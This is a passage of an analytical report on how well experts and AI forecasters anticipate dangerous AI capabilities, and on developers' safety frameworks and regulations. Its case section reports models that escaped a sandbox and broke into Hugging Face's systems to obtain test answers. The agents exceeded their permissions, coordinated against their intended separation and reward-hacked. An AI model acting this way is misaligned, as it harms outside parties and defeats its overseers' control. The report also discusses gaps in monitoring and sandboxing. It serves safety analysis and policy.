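The errors also run in both directions, so evaluators can't correct for them by moving every date earlier. Forecasters predicted progress in virology, hacking and time horizons too late, but were too optimistic about the laboratory novices. Someone who had learned from the 2022 tournament that experts underestimate AI would have raised the forecast for the trial and made it worse. A somewhat safer rule is to expect AI to gain computer-based abilities sooner than experts say, and to be more doubtful about anything that requires work with physical materials. That rule fits these few cases partly because it is based on them, so it needs testing on new ones.

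Some important forecasts are still open. In a pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed, and superforecasters gave 8%. No single benchmark can settle this, so METR bases its measure of progress on what a hypothetical panel of experts would conclude about the models' economic value. METR later found a speed-up at Anthropic, which does not settle the question but makes 8% look low.

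### AI systems as forecasters

Surveying experts is expensive and takes weeks. AI systems can make forecasts cheaply and quickly, and those forecasts have become much better. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions about politics, business, technology and other subjects. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the ten best bots' forecasts and compares the result with the professionals' combined forecast.

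The bots trailed the professional forecasters by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points, over 99 questions, in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using its own set of questions. However, the Institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says models are now close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier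 that they could not compete.

Using a forecasting bot could remove one of Barnett and Thiergart's objections, that evaluators have no track record of forecasts. In an afternoon, a bot could predict when the next models will pass each of the 1,330 tasks from Lu and colleagues' automated search, a job no panel of superforecasters would take on. Evaluators could then score hundreds of these forecasts each time a new model is released and learn how well calibrated the bot is.

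Bots may share people's blind spots, though. Metaculus prompts its own bots with the advice that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, and the success of the "nothing will change" rule in the 2022 tournament supports it. But on AI progress, this habit would have misled forecasters the most. The bots' overall scores cover a mix of subjects, so they don't show whether bots are better than people at predicting dangerous capabilities.

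### Threats that no question names

Someone had to think of each of these abilities before anyone could forecast it. The organisers chose the olympiad, the virology test and the laboratory tasks, and the forecasters supplied probabilities or dates. A panel can therefore help with unlisted threats only if someone writes a question that doesn't specify the threat.

One question in the 2025 survey came close to asking about threats that evaluators had missed. OpenAI would raise the weapons category to "high" if a model could either help someone with basic training create such a weapon or enable an expert to develop "a novel threat vector". The second condition covers threats that nobody has described. Many forecasters argued that a model would find it hard to meet, and according to Epoch's analysis they were right, as far as its author knows. OpenAI still raised the level, which the analysis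 attributes to the first condition. The forecast about new threats therefore received no separate score, although the organisers could easily have split the question in two.

Another approach is to ask forecasters how likely a harm is without specifying how it would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the expert panel how likely it was that a catastrophe from any source would kill more than 10% of the world's population, and how likely AI was to cause one directly. It also asked for some of these probabilities under different scenarios for AI progress. If a forecaster gives a higher risk when progress is fast, the difference estimates the added risk, which should include risk from threats that nobody has listed.

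A panel can therefore, in principle, estimate the risk from unlisted threats without naming any. But it is hard to know whether forecasters include those threats, because someone who imagines five ways for AI to cause a catastrophe may just add up the risks from those five. Evaluators also can't tell from the estimate what to test for or which model will first be able to exploit an unlisted threat. There is also little chance to check the estimate. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the long-term risks, so even a good record of forecasting test scores does not show whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

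## Cases in which models used routes nobody had tested

Forecasting surveys only cover events that somebody thought to ask about. Real incidents don't have that limit, and in 2026 AI models did several things that surprised even their developers. It is tempting to count each one as proof that evaluators cannot see dangers coming, but people can be surprised by different parts of the same event. For each case, we can ask who foresaw:

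- **the ability:** that a model could do this kind of thing at all;
- **the route:** the particular way it did it;
- **the willingness:** that a model would do it without anyone telling it to;
- **the timing:** roughly when it would happen.

Barnett and Thiergart's claim is about whether and when models will be able to use routes that evaluators overlooked. It does not cover whether models will be willing to use them, but autonomy risk depends on that too, because a model that could break into a bank but never tries does no damage.

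| Case | Ability | Route | Willingness | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, from tests of similar models | In outline only | Early signs, which OpenAI did not act on | Vaguely |
| Claude Mythos Preview's hacking, April 2026 | The field, but not the size of the leap | In outline only | Not at issue, since people directed it | Roughly, by another company |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, autumn 2026 | Yes, by July | Named as a possibility in July | Not at issue, since researchers were testing for them | Unknown, because the dates are secret |

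### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum hacking ability. The models inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to get them. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the break-in.

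Writing for Epoch AI the next day, Alexander Barry argued that people should not have been surprised that the models were capable of this. The attack used at least three previously unknown software flaws across the two companies' systems. Barry pointed out that models had already found and combined such flaws in earlier tests. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task AISI estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol had discovered new flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices, while attempting Irregular's tests. Barry concluded that the exact details would have been hard to predict, but that frontier models with their safeguards off could be expected to manage an attack of this kind.

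Barry seems right about the ability, since all of this evidence came from several independent tests and existed before the disclosure. OpenAI's account is compatible with the argument. OpenAI wrote that the incident implies that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Whether they would apply had been an open question, because simulated networks often have no defenders.

The argument is weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the incident. Barry made it afterwards and cites nobody who had given a probability beforehand. The tests also measured models that already existed, so they could give little lead time, and none of them covered the research model that did most of the work in the incident.

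Barry's argument also doesn't answer the claim about unlisted threats. Every test Barry cites is a hacking test, and evaluators had listed hacking as a threat for years. Barry would have had no test results to cite for a threat that nobody had listed.

Evaluators had tested whether models could escape from isolated environments, known as sandboxes. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, outside testers found in the spring that the model was very good at escaping through known flaws and configuration mistakes, but that it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The testers warned that their results were a lower bound, since the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could use. By July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a different sandbox by using a previously unknown flaw. The two results don't measure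 progress, because the models and sandboxes were different, but they show that one model's failure to escape in the spring was not good evidence that a well-configured sandbox would hold a few months later.

### Signs that models would act without instructions

Barry treated the models' decision to attack as separate from their ability to do so. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also separates the two. A model can follow a criminal's instructions, or it can break rules while trying to be useful. A hacking score shows what a model can do when someone tells it to attack, but nobody told these models to attack Hugging Face.

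There was reason to expect something like this, because AI systems have long been prone to reward hacking, or getting a reward in a way their developers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions a boat-racing game in which a program kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Barry mentions a more recent case, in which a model tried to get into the evaluation's infrastructure after AISI accidentally gave it an impossible hacking task.

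Anthropic had also worried that a model might be both willing and able to cause harm. Before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, it spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour in case the model damaged internal systems, a check it had never done before. In the model's system card, published in April, Anthropic warned that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so good at hacking.

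OpenAI had more specific warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about two months before the disclosure. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training had sometimes rewarded these attempts.

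This was more a failure to act on warnings than to predict, although the signs look clearer in hindsight and the people who saw them didn't have the full picture. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but was not running it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

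OpenAI's investigation also suggests which conditions make such behaviour more likely. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during it. The agents rarely gave up, and those that did the most reasoning were mainly responsible. OpenAI later found that a model attacked the infrastructure around this test over 100 times less often when it had ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Evaluators who had checked a model's willingness to attack only in the finished product could have been falsely reassured about its behaviour in the laboratory.

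The cooperation between agents was probably harder to foresee, and it comes closest of anything in the incident to an unlisted threat. OpenAI had meant many of the agents to work separately, but they found ways to share discoveries and divide up the work. OpenAI believes this behaviour began as a generalisation from training in which agents were allowed to work as a team. Together, the agents could do much more than any one of them could alone, so a test that scores agents one at a time could underestimate a group, even if the evaluators elicited each agent's abilities perfectly.

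People had only a vague idea of the timing. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* notes that security experts had warned for years that models would one day carry out complex attacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports a more precise forecast from intelligence agencies, whose joint statement put the timeline at "not years" but months. That was about right, but the statement was about malicious people using AI, and this attack came from a company's own test.

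### How Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's hacking ability

Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. This is plausible, because a model that gets better at repairing security flaws also learns a lot about how they work. But Anthropic's statement rules out only explicit training, so some of the training tasks may still have resembled hacking.

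Early signs during training led Anthropic to expect very strong general capabilities from Mythos Preview, but the system card describes the leap in hacking as demonstrated in testing rather than predicted. Anthropic made an early version available to staff on 24 February. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it announced that it would give the model only to selected partners.

Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits was hard to predict from the scores of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never developed one without human help. When researchers gave Opus 4.6 flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when they repeated the experiment. In another test, the researchers ran models on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got as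 high as the third level only once. Mythos Preview reached the top level, complete control of the program's execution, on ten targets.

The Firefox figure makes the improvement look somewhat broader than it was. Almost all the successful runs relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. But Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws. Across the tests, it could use four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

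In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most concerned that the model could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack. This may help explain why the change looked so sudden, since the success rate for whole attacks can jump while the model improves gradually at each step.

Like the trend in hacking, the earlier trend in general ability would have led an outsider to expect a model this capable later than it arrived. Anthropic tracks general ability with its own version of the Epoch index, which had recently been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to specific advances by its human researchers, which it has not described publicly.

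Outsiders were also working from old information. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6, but staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February. Anyone who judged the best models by that statement would have badly underestimated their ability to exploit flaws.

Evaluators had already listed hacking as a general threat. Anthropic had long tested its models on hacking problems, and AISI describes Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. But evaluators could not have listed the individual flaws in advance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another had survived 16 years of human review and automated testing in the video software FFmpeg. Evaluators didn't need a list of flaws, because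 they could ask the model to find one and check whether it had succeeded.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The flaws described so far were mistakes in programs. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had also found weaknesses in the mathematical methods that keep data secret or prove who sent it. One was in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that experts had reviewed for two years. In about 60 hours, the model found an attack that reduced the expected work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. Neither result threatened a system in use, because nobody had deployed HAWK and full AES was unaffected.

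Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. A forecaster in mid-2025 would therefore have seen only failures, with no trend to extrapolate.

Even in 2026, an evaluator could easily have missed the ability, because a standard test with a plain prompt would probably have recorded a failure. In the first runs on AES, the model stopped and reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher had to push it to look for new ideas, and then to keep going.

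Checking the result was also difficult. The model developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. If a model finds a danger that its evaluators don't understand, they may not recognise it as one, even after reading the model's output.

In July, Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in cryptography that was in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to new methods by mid-2027, instead of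 several years from now.

Anthropic had therefore foreseen both the ability and the general route, as had others. On 29 July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought it was a very good time for AI to learn codebreaking because the world was already replacing its old cryptographic methods. Green's exception was if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptography relies on, which the companies say has not happened.

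Outsiders cannot work out the lead time, because the companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. Anthropic said on 28 July that its published attacks were the strongest it had found so far, and the US government referred to the new discoveries on 2 December. Anthropic therefore probably made its own discovery at most four months after it raised the question, and possibly within days.

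### Which safety frameworks named the threat

In their safety frameworks, developers set out which dangers they watch for and how capable a model must be before they take extra precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that automates research. None of the four is about hacking or cryptography. The research threshold comes closest because it covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security, but Anthropic currently tests for it only in AI research.

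The policy does not try to cover every risk. Anthropic's separate compliance framework defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to include an incident that causes $1 billion in damage, which a cyberattack could do. But the thresholds in the main policy did not trigger the company's most prominent safety decision of the year, as Anthropic states in the system card that the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release.

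OpenAI's framework covers hacking. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level if, without detailed human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems or devise and carry out new strategies for attacking such systems. The definition does not mention cryptography, although breaking a widely used cipher could reasonably count as a new strategy.

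So neither company listed the threat in its thresholds, but both were testing for it. They say they found the weaknesses because they routinely check their models' cryptographic abilities before release. Anthropic had also helped create a public test, CryptanalysisBench, by July. Cryptography therefore counts as an unlisted threat only if we judge the evaluators by their published thresholds and ignore their tests. Barnett and Thiergart's definition depends on the tests, so this case supports their claim less than it first appears to.

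### Warnings that came true

Developers have also given some warnings. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025), OpenAI said it was preparing as though each new model could reach its "High" level for hacking. A model at that level can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins. OpenAI based the warning on the rise in its models' score on hacking competition problems, from 27% in August to 76% in November.

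OpenAI's warning held up well. The company later rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", and the break-in at Hugging Face came seven months after the announcement. OpenAI had also expected other companies' models to become useful for attacks, and Mythos Preview arrived four months after the announcement. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the warning the day it was issued, so it wasn't reconstructed in hindsight.

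OpenAI's statement that each new model "could" reach the level was too vague to score as a forecast. It gave no date or probability, and it would remain true even if no model reached the level. OpenAI also decides for itself when a model has reached the level, so it was judging its own forecast. The statement was still useful for preparation, because a company can build safeguards against a possibility without knowing how likely it is.

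OpenAI has issued other similar warnings. In June 2025, it described how it was preparing for models to reach the "High" level in biology, and it later raised that rating. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. On 1 September, it said Astra had reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The public had 25 days' notice, but Astra already existed when OpenAI gave the warning, so the warning was closer to an early test result than to a forecast.

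All these warnings were about dangers that already had a name, a test and a threshold. They are good evidence that a developer can sometimes see a listed threat coming months ahead, but they don't show whether it could do the same for an unlisted one.

### Why cases cannot show how often evaluators miss something

Case reports can show that misses happen and what kind they are. In these three cases, people had mostly foreseen the general ability but not the details or the date. At Hugging Face, the warnings also failed to reach people who would act on them. But the reports can't show how often evaluators are surprised, because nobody records the times they weren't. Three surprises would mean evaluators missed about 9% of new abilities if they foresaw 30 others, but half if they foresaw only three others.

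Successful foresight is hard to count because when a developer anticipates an ability and adds a safeguard, there is often no incident to record. Collections of cases can include some warnings. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) records OpenAI's December announcement as a "hazard", the OECD monitor's category for a credible risk that has not yet caused harm. To calculate a success rate from such records, someone would have to check which hazards later caused harm and find the warnings that no newspaper reported.

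Axios reports that in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. It is unclear how many more such cases companies have not looked for or not disclosed.

All three cases also come from hacking and the closely related field of codebreaking. Developers test these abilities heavily, and a successful attack is fairly easy to recognise. CSIS expects dangerous abilities in most other fields to emerge less dramatically and less evenly. If a model gained an equally dangerous ability in a field nobody was testing, it might go unnoticed and unreported, leaving no case to study. The known cases therefore probably make evaluators look better at foreseeing abilities than they are, because the threats they overlooked most completely are the least likely to be reported.

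## How developers and regulators act without a forecast

Developers and governments have to decide which models to train, release or restrict without knowing which threats their evaluators have missed. Most of them watch for a few named dangers and promise to act if one appears.

### How a threat gets onto the list

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes how the largest developers choose what to test for. They pick broad areas of risk with the help of experts, then write scenarios of how severe harm could happen. They usually base the scenarios on historical data and on what experts expect models to be able to do.

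The table compares three companies' safety frameworks with the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that the European Union published in July 2025.

| Framework | How a new threat gets onto the list | How early the warning should come | Date for reaching the next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company chooses and explains its criteria | No fixed margin | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The danger has to meet five criteria | At a "High" level, below "Critical" | None |
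| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Analysts trace foreseeable paths to severe harm | Before the next round of tests | None |
| EU code, July 2025 | Four required risks, plus a structured search for others | An "appropriate" margin, with no figure | An estimate for each risk |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how it decided which catastrophic risks to assess. Outsiders can therefore criticise the choice, and Anthropic can add a threat within months. But the policy sets no standard for how thoroughly the company must search for threats.

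OpenAI tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either immediate or irreversible. These criteria make sense for a limited testing budget, but the first two exclude unlisted threats almost by definition. OpenAI counts a danger as plausible only if someone can describe how it would lead to severe harm, and as measurable only if someone can build a test for it. OpenAI also lists dangers it is still researching, which helps with threats that people have noticed but do not yet understand.

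Google DeepMind starts with a severe harm and identifies the minimum capability a model would need to cause it. The company added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. Because two well-informed teams disagreed about whether to include a known danger, their agreement on the other items is weak evidence that the lists are complete.

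The Frontier Model Forum describes a kind of test that gives some protection against unlisted threats. If a new model is broadly weaker than one that developers already consider safe, they can conclude that it is safe too, without going through every threat. This mostly works for models behind the frontier. Even then, the Forum recommends asking experts to look again if the weaker model has a new kind of ability, such as helping with laboratory work in a way that older models could not.

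### From a sixfold buffer to informal estimates

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic planned an explicit safety buffer, a sixfold gap in effective compute between the level at which a test would trigger a warning and the level at which danger would begin. At the growth rates that Bengio and colleagues give, developers would cross that gap in about six to nine months. Anthropic also planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so at least one test would have fallen inside the gap if it had really been sixfold.

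A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes its explanation from October 2024 that its "current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". The company thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but that it might need numerical predictions later. The jump in hacking ability in April 2026 suggests that it needs them now.

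In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It also allowed six months of post-training improvements between full assessments, instead of three, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over careful testing. The longer interval is reasonable if better tests catch more, but nobody can tell whether six months is short enough without knowing the size of the gap.

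Google DeepMind made a similar change. In 2024 it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It later replaced those figures with regular testing and alerts that should go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next round. To set these alerts correctly, the company has to predict how much its models will improve between rounds.

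OpenAI has no numerical buffer, but its "High" level works as a warning for "Critical". OpenAI applies the strictest safeguards to models that have reached "Critical" and to those it forecasts will reach it. In hacking, the two levels turned out to be close together. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was preparing for models to reach "High", and less than nine months later it announced that Astra had reached "Critical".

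Anthropic now says it cannot specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead of passing a fixed test. If Anthropic finds that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Outsiders may therefore learn about such a model only after staff have begun using it.

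### A threshold that is hard to recognise

None of the three companies gives a date for reaching its thresholds, and for some thresholds it would be hard to say what the date referred to. Anthropic, for example, considers AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers AI research automated if progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

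Doubling the growth rate is a demanding standard. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9²). The baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic's models sustained over at least three generations without much help from AI.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other causes slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

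In August, Anthropic said that models had not reached the threshold but that it was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR's later range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, includes values above and below the threshold. A forecaster who had correctly predicted every test score could still be unable to show that the threshold had been crossed.

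Earlier versions had a similar problem. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a previous threshold for automated research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

Thresholds can also be too cautious. In 2023, Anthropic treated a model's early ability to copy itself and survive independently as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it had first chosen did not justify them, and made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing. Without such changes, the list of thresholds would grow with every new concern, and evaluators would have less time for each one. But outsiders need to see the reasons for a change if a company can move a threshold as models approach it.

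### The European code and the American state laws

Developers who sign the EU code agree to divide each risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. This is close to the forecast that Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can make. Developers can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code.

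The code also goes further than the company frameworks in searching for threats. Signatories have to assess four risks: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, using information such as incident records and forecasts of general trends. Their testing must include open-ended exploration that could reveal unexpected behaviour.

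However, a developer estimates dates only for risks it has identified, because an unlisted threat has no tiers. The estimates go to the European AI Office and the public sees at most a summary, so outsiders can't easily score them. But the AI Office could collect the dates from several companies and check them as new models arrive. This would build the track record that Barnett and Thiergart found missing, at least for listed threats.

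American state laws rely less on forecasts. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The state laws also inherited some of the frameworks' limitations. California defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that certain kinds of incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore argue that it had no duty to plan for a threat that nobody foresaw.

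The laws do more about such threats after something has gone wrong. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers can report an incident without having predicted it, and a report about one company's model could lead others to add the threat to their lists, though somebody may already have been hurt by then. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

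### What an outside reviewer could rule out

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best outside evidence of how much current methods can establish. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, even though Anthropic had also shared non-public material.

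In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent security incidents, after three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the new rating as a best guess but considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

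The doubt about detection matters most. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a developer's methods give a reassuring result for 95% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones. A reassuring result then lowers the chance of danger only to about 5.5%. A developer can therefore follow its procedure honestly, get a good result and still learn little about whether the model is dangerous.

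The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto what they wrote, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Their judgement is about models that existed in the summer of 2026. It rests mainly on what those models could not do, so it will become less reassuring as models improve, and somebody will have to predict when it stops being true.

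### Halting development

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and justify each one. Independent experts would review them. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless the experts judged that the assumptions held with very high probability. Developers would keep testing their models, but they could not use the results to argue that a model is safe unless they had justified the assumptions.

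Of the main responses, only this proposal treats ignorance as a reason to act. A regulator could act if the developer were unable to rule out a missed threat, without having to name the threat or guess its date. The rule would also give companies a strong reason to pay for research into better methods, since they could not continue without them.

Barnett and Thiergart think no developer can justify the claim that its list of threats is complete for autonomy risk. A regulator who agreed would have to stop high-risk development immediately, with no clear date for restarting it. The halt would be very harmful because people would lose the benefits of better models, including help repairing the software flaws that attackers could use. Better elicitation could also reveal dangers in existing models during the halt.

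Competition is another difficulty. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do research on the best models. This is a good argument against asking one company to stop alone, but a weaker one against Barnett and Thiergart's proposal for a regulation that would bind every developer in a country. Companies elsewhere could still continue unless their governments adopted the same rule.

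A halt would also make it harder to build a track record of forecasts, since there would be fewer new models to test them on. Researchers could still practise forecasting on small models, or on abilities that nobody has yet measured in existing models.

### Committing in advance to act

Most developers have chosen if-then commitments, under which the company takes certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can decide who will act and how without predicting when they will need to, because a test result triggers the response.

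The approach has had some success with biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a new model had reached the relevant threshold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has since seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for such weapons. Amodei was defending the company against critics, so his claim isn't independent evidence, but it describes the kind of result a tripwire should produce.

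If-then commitments depend on the list of threats more than any other response does, because a threat that isn't listed can't trigger one. They also depend on companies keeping them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It now promises to delay development of highly capable models if it clearly has the lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It says it may also pause in other cases.

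Critics say that Anthropic has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A rigid rule can indeed force a company to stop over a badly chosen threshold, like the early one for self-copying. But a promise that depends on what competitors do is least likely to apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Mengesha and colleagues say that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one.

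Companies also act without a threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face prompted the decision. Companies could commit in advance to slowing down after any serious surprise, such as a model attacking outsiders or beating a forecast by a wide margin. This commitment would cover some unlisted threats, but only after a model had shown that it could exploit them.

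### Preparing for whatever comes

Governments can also prepare their response to a crisis without predicting its cause. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a model that escapes to rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge and whether it would have the legal power to shut the computers down, even if they don't know how likely such an escape is. Many of the answers would be the same however the model escaped.

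Britain's pandemic planning shows the danger of preparing for one scenario. The government knew that a pandemic was likely and put influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a more systematic method:

1. Choose broad classes of crisis. They used loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.
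2. Write scenarios that differ as much as possible. They chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and looked for a scenario for each combination. This gives 2³ = 8 per class.
3. List what a government might need to do, with each item pairing an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployed models".
4. Rate whether each action would apply in each scenario, whether the government could do it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might cause.
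5. Rank the actions according to what the government wants, such as helping in as many scenarios as possible or protecting against the very worst ones.

In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the top two general abilities under nearly every ranking. When the researchers counted only actions that could stop a crisis by themselves, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models rose to 32%. A government that prepared only broadly useful abilities could therefore lack the one needed to end a particular crisis.

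These results are very preliminary. The team itself rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and presents the numbers as an illustration of the method.

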